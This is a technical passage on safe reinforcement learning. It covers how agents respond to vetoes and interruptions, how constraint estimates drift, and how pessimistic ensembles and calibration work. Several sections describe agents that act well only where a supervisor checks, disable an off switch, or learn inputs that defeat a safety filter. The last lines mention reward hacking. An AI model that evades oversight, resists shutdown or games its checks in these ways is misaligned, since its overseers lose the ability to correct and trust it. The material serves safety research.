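Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, describe this situation as a modified-action Markov decision process. It consists of an ordinary decision process and a function $P_A(a\mid\pi,s)$, which gives the probability that an agent with policy π executes action *a* in state *s*. Without overrides, this is simply π(*a*|*s*). For a veto that permits only the actions in a set *C*(*s*), it can be

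$$P_A(a\mid\pi,s)=\begin{cases}\pi(a\mid s)/Z(s)&\text{if }a\in C(s)\\[2pt]0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where *Z*(*s*) is the total probability that the policy gives to permitted actions. If the robot's policy chooses the shortcut with probability 0.8, the detour with 0.15 and waiting with 0.05, a veto on the shortcut raises the last two to 0.75 and 0.25. $P_A$ can depend on the whole policy, so the model also covers a supervisor who tests the agent in a simulation and intervenes because of what it does there.

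Langlois and Everitt compare Q-learning, two versions of Sarsa, and evolution strategies. Evolution strategies vary a whole policy and keep the changes that raise its total reward. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa credit the reward to the executed action, but they differ in the next action their updates assume.

| Learner | Next action in its update | Overrides it takes into account |
|---|---|---|
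| Q-learning | The best one by its own values | None |
| Virtual Sarsa | One drawn from its own policy, before any override | None |
| Empirical Sarsa | The one the agent executes, after any override | Later ones, but not the present one |
| Evolution strategies | No such update | All |

Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa converge to the optimal values for a world without overrides, even though the agent trains with overrides. Virtual Sarsa is on-policy, so it is a counterexample to earlier researchers' suspicion that overrides affect what on-policy learners learn but not what off-policy learners learn.

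When driving on is vetoed in the two-step corridor, Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa still value entering at 9. Empirical Sarsa uses the robot's real next action, which is to turn back, so it values entering at 0 and the robot takes the detour. But inside the corridor, Empirical Sarsa still ranks driving on above turning back, because it values driving on as if the robot had done it. This is harmless under action masking, but under action replacement the robot could keep proposing a forbidden action forever.

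The convergence proofs assume that the learners store their values in tables and that the agent executes every action in every state infinitely often. A strict veto breaks the second assumption, so the goal value of a forbidden action stays where it was when the veto began. Empirical Sarsa may also have no stable policy to converge to. The appendix to *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* gives a counterexample in which a supervisor replaces an action only if the policy always chooses it. The replacement makes another action look better, but if the policy never chooses the original action, no replacement happens and that action looks best.

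### Tests with a supervisor, an off switch and whisky

Langlois and Everitt built a small environment to show these differences. An agent chooses between a simulated task and the real one, but one time in ten it gets the version it didn't choose. Completing the task properly earns a reward of 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, and the agent can get 1 point more by exploiting a flaw in the reward. Before a real task, a supervisor checks what the agent's policy would do in simulation. If it would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent loses 3 points.

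| Learner | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |

The averages follow from the rewards if one ignores discounting. An agent that always completed the task properly would average 1.8. Each method produced the same policy in all 100 training runs.

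Evolution strategies earned the most reward by behaving well only where the supervisor was looking. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably preferable despite their low reward, because the supervisor keeps catching them, which makes the flaw in the reward obvious. Empirical Sarsa steers towards states where no supervisor intervenes, though it doesn't adapt its current action to get past the supervisor. In our robot, a goal learner of this type could learn to prefer a dark corridor where the constraint learner can't detect people.

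Two further gridworlds show why neither response to overrides is always right. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent unless the agent first disables its off switch. In the other, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, but this makes many of its later actions random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the switch alone but drank the whisky, while Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies disabled the switch and avoided the whisky. A designer would want the agent to ignore the off switch but account for the whisky's effect on its actions.

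The designer can get either result by choosing which action to record. If the learner records the action it proposed before the whisky changed it, it treats the random movements as part of its environment, and even Q-learning will avoid the whisky. If the learner records the executed action, it ignores the override. This choice is available only when the override depends on what the policy does in the current state, so it wouldn't work for the supervisor who runs simulations.

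### Credit for a replaced action

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists several ways to record a replaced action. Suppose the robot proposes the shortcut, worth 10 to the goal learner, and the arbiter makes it wait, which is worth 2.

| What the goal learner records | Effect |
|---|---|
| The shortcut, with the outcome of waiting | The shortcut's value falls towards 2, and the robot starts to propose the detour |
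| The shortcut, with the outcome of waiting and a penalty | The shortcut's value falls below 2 |
| Waiting, with its outcome | The shortcut keeps its value of 10 |
| Waiting with its outcome, and the shortcut with the penalty | Both values change |

If a mask has already removed the shortcut from a list of separate actions, the robot can't propose it, so the first and third options are the same.

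With continuous actions, crediting the outcome to the proposed action loses information. Suppose the robot may drive at up to 1 metre per second near people, and the arbiter lowers any faster speed to 1. Proposals of 1.5 and 3 metres per second then have the same outcome, so the goal learner gets no signal to move from one towards the other. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* calls this action aliasing. Crediting the executed speed instead doesn't help methods that improve a policy by small adjustments, because changing the proposal from 3 to 2.9 leaves the executed speed at 1.

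The paper proves that both ways of assigning credit have the same optimal values, but they can affect learning differently. The researchers tested both on a pendulum, a quadrotor, a navigation task and building energy control. With TD3, a method whose policy always picks the same action in a given state, crediting the proposal did clearly better on every task except the pendulum. Several runs that credited the executed action failed to converge. With A2C, whose policy is random, the two produced identical updates.

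A common remedy is a penalty that grows with the distance between the proposed and executed actions, so proposing 3 metres per second scores worse than proposing 1.5. With A2C, the penalty improved results substantially for the pendulum and the quadrotor and slightly for the building, but made navigation slightly worse. With TD3, crediting the executed action worked at least as well as crediting the proposal with a penalty when training included a separate penalty learner or a similar term in the objective, but it took 3 to 12 times as much computing time.

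Such a penalty teaches the robot to avoid being overruled, which usually means proposing safer actions. But the robot can also avoid the penalty by going where the constraint learner fails to recognise danger. According to Langlois and Everitt, Saunders and colleagues saw an agent learn to produce inputs that defeated a learned action filter. A penalty for every intervention would make defeating the filter more rewarding.

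### Learning as if nobody had interrupted

An interruption temporarily replaces the agent's policy with another, such as one that stops the robot. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) study how to make an agent safely interruptible, meaning that it does not learn to prevent or seek interruptions. They prove that Q-learning is already safely interruptible, and that a designer can easily make Sarsa so by using a next action from the uninterrupted policy in its update, as Virtual Sarsa does.

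Their definition requires a learned policy that would eventually be optimal if the interruptions stopped for good. The agent then has no reason to resist the off switch, but it doesn't learn the constraint. If the interruptions had kept our robot off the shortcut, it would take the shortcut as soon as they stopped.

When several agents learn together, interrupting one can change what another learns. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often brakes by hand, but he doesn't when Bob's car is close behind because he fears a crash. Braking slows both cars, so Bob's car learns to prevent it by following too closely. When it snows and Adam needs to brake, he is afraid to because Bob's car is too close.

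El Mhamdi and colleagues replace the requirement of an optimal policy with two conditions that apply to each step of learning:

- Even as the probability of obeying an interruption approaches 1, the agents must still try every combination of actions in every state infinitely often.
- Given the current values, the state and the action, the probability of obeying an interruption must not affect how the values change.

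One schedule that meets the first condition ignores interruptions with probability *c*/ln *t* at step *t*. With *c* = 1, the agent still ignores about 7 per cent of interruptions after a million steps. El Mhamdi and colleagues designed the schedule for an operator who tries to interrupt every agent at every step, and they expect that the probability could fall faster in practice. But a veto that must hold every time can't use a schedule that ignores any interruptions, so this guarantee doesn't apply to it.

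Q-learning meets the second condition if each agent observes everyone's actions and stores a value for every combination, but not if each agent observes only its own actions. Suppose two agents choose 0 or 1 and earn a reward when their choices match. Interruptions make the first agent choose 0 and the second choose 1. Suppose also that the second agent already prefers 1 and explores 20 per cent of the time. Without interruptions, the first agent's choice of 0 earns a reward 10 per cent of the time. If the second agent obeys 90 per cent of its interruptions, this falls to 1 per cent, and the first agent learns a lower value for choosing 0.

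The agents can avoid this if they receive a signal whenever any of them is interrupted and discard those steps. This works only if the interruption doesn't depend on how the step turned out. If an operator marks every step that ends in a particular state as interrupted, the agents will learn that they can't reach that state. Likewise, if a designer deleted every step on which a person appeared in front of a robot, the robot would learn that people never appear there.

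### How a working veto removes its own evidence

The constraint learner has to record the executed action, even if the goal learner records the proposed one. Suppose the robot proposes the shortcut, but the arbiter makes it wait and nobody gets hurt. If the constraint learner credits this harmless outcome to the shortcut, its estimate for the shortcut rises from −8 towards 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate passes the limit of −2 after the arbiter has replaced the shortcut 14 times, and the veto no longer blocks it.

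With correct records, a veto still takes away the data on which it depends:

1. Early in training, the robot takes the shortcut and collides with people, and the constraint learner's estimate falls to −8.
2. The veto removes the shortcut, and the collisions stop.
3. New experience now contains only the detour and waiting. If the learner trains on its latest 100,000 steps, the last collision disappears from its data after another 100,000.
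4. Further training changes the network's parameters, but no new data corrects the estimate for the shortcut.
5. If the estimate rises above −2, the veto admits the shortcut. The goal learner still values it at 10, so the robot takes it.
6. The next collision lowers the estimate again, and the cycle can restart.

A table of values doesn't drift in this way, because an entry changes only when the robot executes the corresponding action. But the table can become outdated if the world changes, and estimates that are too strict go uncorrected. An estimate that is too lenient leads to an accident that corrects it, but if the detour has a value of −2.5, which is too strict, the robot never takes it and so never learns that it is acceptable.

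In a neural network, many estimates share parameters, so learning about one action can change the estimate for another. The change may go in either direction, but weight decay, a common training technique, pushes towards leniency. It shrinks all parameters slightly at each update to keep the network from fitting noise. A constraint value of zero means no harm, so estimates that no data supports drift towards "harmless". If weight decay shrinks the estimate for the shortcut by 1 per cent per training round, the estimate goes from −8 to above −2 in 138 rounds, while the collision count stays at zero.

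The error can also spread to earlier states. When a pedestrian steps out, the correct constraint values are −5 for braking and −9 for swerving. If the estimate for swerving drifts to −1, an off-policy constraint learner values this emergency at −1 instead of −5. With γ = 0.9, the action that led to it then gets a value of −0.9 instead of −4.5, so a veto with a limit of −2 allows it.

### Keeping forbidden actions in the training data

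Balogh measured how large the error in a harm estimate can be when the estimate covers only current behaviour. One network estimated the harm of actions while another learned to act. When the first network trained on situations and actions as often as they occurred, its error on that behaviour was 10⁻⁶, but its error across all situations and actions was 13 to 27 per cent. Training it on unchosen actions as well removed this difference. The experiment measured gaps in coverage, not drift over time, but a veto creates the same kind of gap.

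Simulated violations fill such gaps without hurting anyone, but they require a model that predicts the consequences of forbidden actions, and the constraint learner will learn the model's mistakes. For example, if the simulated corridor is always empty, more simulated runs only increase the learner's confidence that the shortcut is safe.

Designers can also keep real violations in a separate store and mix them into later training, but they need to keep the harmless outcomes of the same actions too. If passing close to a person causes a collision (scored −1) once in a hundred times, a learner that retrains only on the collision will value the action at −1 instead of −0.01. Stored violations come from past conditions, so they can't reveal a new hazard or show that an old one has gone.

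Freezing the constraint learner stops drift altogether. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) recommends computing a safety filter once and reusing it for different tasks, as long as the environment and the definition of failure stay the same. But a frozen learner won't adapt if the corridor gets busier, and a new goal learner may lead the robot into states where the frozen estimates were never accurate.

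Balogh allows learning to continue but checks each update before accepting it. The program tries to recover a fixed set of judgements from the updated network by a set margin, and rejects the update if it can't. One test used further training to make the network's internal representations of a harmless and a harmful response more alike. The protected networks still completed all 270 speech episodes without using a harmful word. The method protects only judgements that someone has already verified, and verifying them was feasible in this small world.

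A simpler version of the same idea is to re-rate a fixed list of forbidden actions after every training round. If the estimate for the shortcut rises from −8 to −5, the designer can see the drift while the veto still works, even though a longer record without collisions wouldn't show it.

### Training with the veto or adding it later

If the designer adds the veto only at deployment, the constraint learner sees violations during training, which may be acceptable in simulation. But the goal learner learns to plan without the veto, so it may keep attempting unsafe actions, like the robot that repeatedly enters the corridor and turns back. Oh and colleagues cite earlier studies that reported this behaviour.

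The veto also changes which states the robot visits. Suppose the robot took the shortcut in 95 of 100 training runs and the detour in the other five. Once the veto is active, it takes the detour every time, relying on estimates learned from only those five runs. Both learners may be inaccurate on the detour, even if their average error during training was small.

Oh and colleagues prove that training with a filter need not reduce final performance. Their filter permits an action exactly when the agent can stay safe afterwards, and replaces every other action with a permitted one. The goal learner treats the filter as part of its environment. Every safe policy remains available, because the filter never changes a safe action. Proposing an unsafe action cannot earn more reward than a safe policy could, because the filter replaces that action with a safe one. The best policy with the filter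 therefore earns as much reward as the best safe policy.

The theorem requires the agent to start in a safe state and to use the same perfect filter in training and deployment. The filter must also stay fixed, so the theorem doesn't cover a constraint learner that keeps learning. With an imperfect filter, the goal learner can increase its reward by finding harmful actions that the filter allows.

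Oh and colleagues tested two filters on a simulated car that had to reach a goal among pillars or drive quickly around a circle without hitting the walls. Both filters relied on a learned fallback policy. One also simulated whether the fallback could stop the car safely after each proposed action, and it allowed no violations in five training runs per task. The other used learned safety values alone and allowed some violations, though fewer than either of two unfiltered comparison methods. The policies trained with filters earned at least as much reward as the others.

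These counts exclude the earlier training of the fallback policy and the safety values in a simulator. The comparison methods had no filter at any stage, so the results don't show how much worse it would have been to add one only at deployment. The results support learning the constraint first, where violations are harmless, and then training the goal learner under the same veto that will apply in deployment.

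Removing the arbiter's veto after training would be dangerous even if the robot had never caused an accident while the veto was in place. A goal learner that is updated as if its proposals had been carried out may have learned that proposing 3 metres per second is as good as proposing 1, because the arbiter always reduced the speed to 1. Without the veto, the robot would drive at 3 metres per second.

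## Pessimistic estimates of the constraint

A designer can rarely remove every error from a constraint learner, but can deliberately bias its estimates low, so that most mistakes make the robot wait or take a longer route and few hurt anyone. A common method is to train several networks on the same constraint signal and use the lowest of their values.

The minimum-preference rule also takes a minimum, but over values for different aims. The gap between the shortcut's goal value of 10 and its constraint value of −8 reflects a real conflict, which more data won't remove. When three networks estimate the shortcut's harm at −1.5, −7 and −9, at least two of them are wrong, because all three are estimating the same quantity. Taking the lowest estimate is a precaution against such errors. This step happens inside the constraint learner, so a designer can combine it with any arbitration rule, including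 the sum rule.

### Independent errors and shared blind spots

With *k* networks, two common pessimistic estimates are

$$\min_{j}Q_c^{(j)}(s,a)\qquad\text{and}\qquad m(s,a)-\beta\,\sigma(s,a)$$

where *m* is the mean of the networks' values, σ their standard deviation, and β sets the amount of caution. For −1.5, −7 and −9, both formulas give about −9 if β is 1. With two networks and β = 1 they are identical, because the standard deviation of two numbers is half the gap between them. Many papers count harm as a positive cost, so they take the highest estimate or add the spread. An underestimated cost in those papers is a constraint value that is too high here.

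Suppose the networks' errors are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviation 4. The true values are −8 for the shortcut and −1 for the detour, and the veto's limit is −2.

| Estimate used | Shortcut wrongly admitted | Detour correctly admitted |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 6.7% | 60% |
| Mean of three | 0.5% | 67% |
| Lowest of three | 0.03% | 21% |

Averaging improves both decisions. Taking the lowest value almost rules out the dangerous mistake, but it also blocks the detour about 80% of the time.

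These figures depend on the errors being independent. Suppose that every network misses the hazard in 2 per cent of cases, and that in the rest each one misses it independently with probability 10 per cent. One network then fails in 11.8 per cent of cases, three in 2.1 per cent and ten in 2.0 per cent, and adding more can't bring the rate below 2 per cent.

The spread between the networks' estimates does not reveal a mistake they all share. If none of the networks can detect people in the corridor, they might value the shortcut at −1.5, −1.6 and −1.7. Even the lowest of these is above the limit of −2, so the shortcut is allowed. The standard deviation is only 0.08, so β would have to be about 5 for the estimate to fall below the limit, and 78 for it to match the shortcut's true value when people are there.

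In practice, the networks in an ensemble often share errors that their disagreement doesn't reveal. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) trains networks that share a design and data and differ only in their initial weights. Such networks tend to disagree where data is scarce, which makes the spread useful. But a missing sensor or a faulty collision signal affects them all alike, and when harm is rare, networks that have seen no accidents may all predict none. In a navigation task with rare costs, the paper's cautious estimate did not overestimate the cost early in training, when the robot most needed it to.

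### Distrusting the actions the agent prefers

Another approach doesn't rely on disagreement. In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), a single critic estimates the probability of a catastrophic failure. Training raises this estimate for actions that the current policy would choose and lowers it for actions in the stored data. The critic $Q_C$ minimises

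$$\alpha\big(-E_{a\sim\pi}[Q_C(s,a)]+E_{a\sim D}[Q_C(s,a)]\big)+\tfrac12E_D\big[(Q_C(s,a)-T)^2\big]$$

where *D* is the stored data, *T* the usual learning target, and α the strength of the adjustment. For a table of values, the minimum is at

$$Q_C(s,a)=T+\alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{b(a\mid s)}-1\right)$$

where *b* is the action's share of the stored data for that state. Suppose the data contains the shortcut 20 per cent of the time and the detour 80 per cent, while the current policy prefers them the other way round. With α = 0.05, one such update adds 0.15 to the shortcut's estimated failure probability. This counteracts the goal learner's tendency to seek out actions whose danger the critic has missed.

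However, the same update subtracts about 0.04 from the detour's estimate. The critic is pessimistic on average over the policy's choices, but it can be too optimistic about a particular action. An arbiter that searches all the actions may find such an action.

The agent rejects any action whose failure probability, as estimated by the critic, exceeds a threshold. It samples actions from its policy until one passes, and after 100 failed attempts it takes the sampled action with the lowest estimate. The threshold is $(1-\gamma)(\chi-\hat V)$, where χ is the permitted failure probability per run and $\hat V$ is the failure rate in the previous round of training. If χ is 0.03, γ is 0.99 and the last failure rate was 0.01, an action passes only if its estimated failure probability is at most 0.0002.

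Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove a bound, which holds with high probability, on how far each new policy's failure probability $V_C$ can exceed χ:

$$V_C-\chi\;\le\;\frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_C\sqrt{2\delta}}{(1-\gamma)^2}-\frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma}+\zeta$$

Here ζ is the sampling error in the measured failure rate, Δ is the critic's average overestimate of the danger, and δ is a limit on how much the policy may change in one update. $\epsilon_C$ is the largest average change in failure risk that the new policy causes in any state. The bound can be too loose to be useful. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and $\epsilon_C$ = 0.1, the first term on the right is 140, although a probability can't exceed 1. Δ would have to be 1.4 to cancel that term, which is more than the whole range of a probability.

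The experimental results are more encouraging. The researchers tested the method on five simulated robot tasks, including pushing a block without toppling it and walking on four legs without falling. The method cut the failure rate during training by up to 50 per cent compared with earlier safe-exploration methods, with similar or better task rewards. A competing method that used an ensemble also came close to zero failures eventually, but the conservative critic did so much sooner. These results come from four random seeds per task.

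Even with χ set to zero, the agent failed quite a few times early in training. It learns what a failure is only by failing, so pessimism can't keep it safe from the first step unless the critic already has some relevant data.

### Collecting violations in advance

*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) supplies that data before the task begins. People or simple programs deliberately produce violations under controlled conditions, for example by steering the agent towards the nearest obstacle. These examples are used to train a risk critic and a recovery policy. During the task, the recovery policy takes over whenever the critic rates the proposed action's risk above a threshold.

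The researchers measured the ratio of successes to violations, adding 1 to both counts to avoid dividing by zero. In six simulated tasks, Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next-best method. On a surgical robot that had to avoid obstacles using camera images, it was 3 times as high, based on three runs per method. This ratio measures a trade-off between success and safety, so it doesn't show whether a constraint binds. An agent with 99 successes and 9 violations gets the same score as one with 999 successes and 99 violations.

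In a task that required a robot to pull out one block without toppling others, removing the training on prior violations made the results much worse. Stopping all later updates to the critic and recovery policy hurt the results far less. The robot normally received 20,000 recorded steps, but 1,000 were enough for good performance. These results support learning the constraint first, at least when someone can stage representative violations.

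In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation occurred, so the critic had detected the danger, but the robot had started recovering too late or could not escape. In the block task, a recovery policy that planned ahead with a learned model did much better than one that didn't. Thananjeyan and colleagues suspect that planning compensated for errors in the critic. A more pessimistic critic would start the recovery sooner, but it wouldn't make the recovery policy more capable.

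### Correcting underestimated costs

Much of the later work on pessimism concerns agents that learn the weight of a constraint during training. They use a form of the sum rule with a limit *d* on the expected cost:

$$\max_\pi\min_{\lambda\ge0}\;E\big[Q_r(s,a)-\lambda\,(Q_c(s,a)-d)\big]$$

$Q_r$ is the value of the task reward, and $Q_c$ is a positive cost. The weight λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, rises while the estimated cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. If the true cost is 12, the limit 10 and the estimate 9, λ falls when it should rise. Wu and colleagues argue that cost estimates therefore need to be more accurate than reward estimates. Reward estimates can be far off and still rank the actions correctly, but a cost estimate that is only slightly off can be on the wrong side of the limit.

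The errors also tend to be in the unsafe direction. When training minimises a noisy cost estimate, it favours actions whose costs are underestimated, just as taking the maximum in Q-learning favours overestimated values. Wu and colleagues compared a standard off-policy method's predictions with the average discounted cost over 100 real episodes. They found that the method severely underestimated the cost and frequently violated the limit.

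The problem also occurs in on-policy learning. In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) compared cost estimates from two widely used on-policy methods, constrained policy optimisation and PID Lagrangian, with averages over 1,000 episodes. Both methods consistently underestimated costs during training in the environments tested.

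Wu and colleagues replace the single estimate with the mean of the networks' estimates plus a multiple of their spread. This makes the agent safer but can reduce its reward, so they add a quadratic penalty that steadies the policy near the limit. New data then comes mostly from similar behaviour, so the networks' estimates differ less and the added safety margin shrinks. This is reasonable if the estimates have become accurate, but the margin would also disappear if they all shared the same error.

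This method, conservative augmented Lagrangian (CAL), was tested on simulated navigation and movement tasks, with six random seeds each. It matched the best on-policy methods in reward and safety with much less data and fewer violations during training. Without the spread term, violations rose significantly, and in two navigation tasks the agent never learned to stay within the limit. Adding networks usually reduced costs, but the overall effect was modest.

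CAL also ran on a real advertising platform, where it placed bids for 47,244 advertisers and had to meet each one's target return on investment. In the fourth week, its violation rate was 17.3 per cent, compared with 19.5 to 23.1 per cent for four other methods. It also brought in more than twice as much in payments as the next-best method. Even the lowest of these violation rates is far above what a binding constraint would allow.

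Gao and colleagues' agent stores the unsafe states it has already encountered in a memory and adds an extra cost when its current state resembles them. Each of the nearest remembered states contributes $0.001/(l^2+0.001)$ to a similarity score, where *l* is its distance from the current state. The contribution is 1 for an identical state and 0.09 at a distance of 0.1. Before rescaling, the extra cost is the square root of the similarity score. A further correction reduces the extra cost when the cost estimate is already too high.

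In their experiments, this significantly reduced violations without much loss of reward. Unlike an ensemble, the memory adds caution near a known hazard even when the cost estimates there are low and have little uncertainty. It doesn't add caution near a hazard unlike anything the agent has met. The memory stores the unsafe states that the previous version of the policy visited, so a policy that avoids a hazard may stop supplying examples of it.

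### Being pessimistic about reward and safety together

An agent can also use the lowest estimate of its reward. If it takes the minimums for reward and safety separately, it may plan for a combination that no network predicts. For example, one network might predict a safety value of −8 and a reward value of 10 for an action, while another predicts −1 for safety and 2 for reward. The separate minimums are −8 and 2, which is worse than either network's prediction.

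Choosing the network with the lower total creates a different problem, because a pessimistic total can include an optimistic safety estimate. The totals here are 2 and 1, so the agent uses the second network, whose safety value of −1 is the more optimistic of the two.

In COP-Q, Li and colleagues use the correlation between the two kinds of estimate. They first reduce the safety estimate by an amount that depends only on its own spread. The reduction in the reward estimate also depends on the correlation ρ. If both objectives have equal weight, the pessimistic estimates are

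$$Q_c'=m_c-\frac{\beta\sigma_c}{\sqrt2},\qquad Q_r'=m_r-\frac{\beta\sigma_r}{\sqrt2}\left(\rho+\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\right)$$

Here $Q_c$ is a safety value, so higher is better. For a simulated humanoid, the average correlation was −0.41. With β = 1, this halves the reduction in the reward estimate, from 0.71 to 0.36 standard deviations, without changing the reduction for safety.

The next table gives the average number of falls in 1,000 test episodes, after ten training runs per method.

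| Method | Hopper | Two-legged walker | Four-legged robot | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate minimums, shared networks | 19 | 88 | 21 | 970 |
| Separate minimums, separate networks | 16 | 19 | 22 | 912 |
| Network with the lower total | 253 | 62 | 31 | 968 |
| COP-Q | 7 | 13 | 23 | 31 |

The humanoid results suggest that too much pessimism about reward can also harm safety, because an agent that learns too slowly may never learn to stay upright. However, the safety signal in this test included forward speed as well as staying upright. When the researchers used only a binary signal for staying upright, COP-Q had no safety advantage over separate minimums with separate networks, and its training was unstable for the hopper and the humanoid. The networks' safety estimates barely differed, so their spread and correlation contained little useful information. Many real constraint learners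 have this kind of signal, with a 1 for a rare accident and a 0 otherwise.

In navigation tasks with a cost limit, CAL was too cautious. It had almost no cost but earned much less reward than COP-Q, which stayed within or close to the limit. Both agents treat the limit as a bound on average cost, so COP-Q's higher reward comes partly from using more of the cost that the limit allows.

The average itself can hide rare disasters. Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, train critics to estimate the distribution of future costs. Their method, COX-Q, pools the estimates from all critics and discards some of the lowest ones to counteract underestimation. It can also use the average of only the worst outcomes to decide which actions to explore. The elixir in Malfaz and Salichs's virtual world has an average harm of 0.6 across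 all outcomes, but 6 across the worst tenth.

COX-Q also restricts how far exploration can depart from the current policy, to keep the estimated average cost within the limit. Li and colleagues report good safety and efficient learning in movement, navigation and driving simulations. They acknowledge that this control assumes accurate cost estimates and is unreliable when the critics have too little data, especially early in training. Pessimistic estimates have made off-policy learning considerably safer since 2020, but the shortage of data early in training remains a problem.

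### Calibrating the limit on held-out data

Instead of choosing β by trial and error, a designer can measure how wrong the learner is on cases that it hasn't trained on. For each of *n* cases, the designer subtracts the observed outcome from the estimate and sorts the differences. To allow an error rate α, the designer then takes the difference *q* at position

$$\lceil(n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

counting from the smallest, and raises the veto's limit from *L* to *L* + *q*. With 99 cases and an error rate of 5 per cent, *q* is the 95th difference. The method is a form of conformal prediction and works for any learner, however its errors are distributed. The chance that a new case passes the veto and then turns out worse than *L* is at most 5 per cent.

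The proof's main assumption is that the new case and the held-out cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. The new difference is then equally likely to take any position among the 100, so it exceeds the 95th smallest of the old differences at most 5 per cent of the time.

An arbiter easily breaks this assumption. It chooses among many actions and prefers rewarding ones, so the actions it executes are not a random sample of those it rates. The error rate is also an average over all cases, so if only 3 per cent of cases are harmful, the veto could misclassify every one of them and still meet a 5 per cent error limit.

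The designer can avoid the selection problem by testing complete runs of the agent, including its arbiter, and counting collisions. If the learners and the limit stay fixed, 299 independent runs without a collision give 95 per cent confidence that the collision probability is below 1 per cent per run. The result holds only for the conditions tested, so a busier corridor or a new goal learner would require new runs.

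### Choosing a module by its expected error

Pessimistic estimates can also decide which learner to trust. Ring and Schaul, in *Q-error as a Selection Mechanism in Modular Reinforcement-Learning Systems*, divide one task among several simple modules. Each estimates the value of every action and how far off that estimate is likely to be. The agent usually follows the module with the highest score

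$$L_i(s,a)=Q_i(s,a)-|p_i(s,a)|$$

where $p_i$ is the predicted error. A module that expects to be wrong therefore has less influence. In one test, the right move depended on whether two inputs were the same, which no single linear module can represent. Two modules solved the task quickly, and 16 learned it even faster. In another, modules moved a small window over a black-and-white image towards rewarded positions, and performance approached the maximum as the number of modules grew.

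All these modules estimate the same reward, so the method doesn't settle conflicts between different goals. If the robot applied it to a goal module and a constraint module, the robot would select the goal module whenever that module's values were higher and its predicted errors were small.

Choosing the constraint module with the highest pessimistic score is also risky. Suppose one module values the shortcut at −1 with a predicted error of 0.5, and another values it at −8 with a predicted error of 1. Subtracting the errors gives scores of −1.5 and −9. The agent uses the higher score, so a veto with a limit of −2 admits the shortcut. The modules predict their errors from the mismatch between successive estimates and rewards. A module that predicts no harm and has encountered none has no such mismatch, so its predicted error can be low even when its estimate is wrong. Taking the lowest score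 would be safer for a constraint, although modules outside their area of expertise might then block almost everything.

### Pessimism with a mentor

An ensemble trained on harmless data may have no member that predicts an unfamiliar disaster. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, design an idealised agent that always considers such disasters. It has a single reward and a large set of world-models, which are hypotheses about how the world responds to actions. It updates their probabilities as it gains experience. At each step, it takes the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds β, then follows the policy with the best worst case among them:

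$$\pi^\beta=\arg\max_\pi\;\min_{\nu\in\mathcal M^\beta}V_\nu^\pi$$

$V_\nu^\pi$ is the expected reward of policy π if model ν is true. Here β is a share of probability, no longer a multiple of the spread.

Such an agent would explore very little on its own, so it can ask a mentor to choose an action. To decide whether to ask, it samples one world-model and one model of the mentor from its current beliefs and calculates the value the mentor would achieve. It asks the mentor when this value exceeds its own pessimistic value by more than a random positive amount, or when its own pessimistic value is zero. In the long run, the agent does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability of asking approaches zero.

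The safety theorem concerns any event *E* that has never happened, such as a particular kind of accident. The probability that the agent never causes *E* for the first time by its own action is at least

$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}$$

where *w*(μ) is the initial probability of the true world-model μ. The proof imagines a second model that matches the true one until *E* happens and gives zero reward forever afterwards. Until then, both models predict the same observations, so no experience can count against the second one. The constant $c_E$ is its initial probability relative to the true model's. If β is high enough, the second model stays in the set the agent considers. Causing *E* then has a pessimistic value of zero, so the agent does something else or asks the mentor.

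Nobody has to describe the accident *E* in advance or even be able to recognise it. But the true world-model must be among the agent's hypotheses, and the mentor's real policy must be among its models of the mentor. Observed rewards must stay above some positive minimum, and a program must be able to detect *E* within the computing limits that define the set of models. The mentor must avoid causing *E* when the agent asks for help.

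The required pessimism can be extreme. If the true model starts with a probability of 0.01 and $c_E$ is 0.001, keeping the failure probability below 1 per cent requires a β of 0.9999999. Cohen and Hutter point out that a long initial period under the mentor's control could raise the probability of the true model and so allow a lower β. They don't offer a practical algorithm for a powerful agent, because the calculations are feasible only for very simple sets of models.

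The theorem covers only events that have never happened before, so if a robot has already hit someone in the corridor, it doesn't rule out another such collision. The robot's caution also extends to harmless new actions. If the mentor never takes the detour, a sufficiently pessimistic robot probably won't take it either. The robot can still improve on the mentor by choosing the better of the mentor's actions more often. For example, if the mentor tosses a coin to pick between two actions, the robot learns to favour the one with the higher reward.

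### Separate scores in language models

Developers of language models face a similar problem when they train separate models to score how helpful and how harmless an answer is. A language model trained to maximise a learned score tends to produce answers that score higher than they should. Researchers call this reward hacking or overoptimisation.

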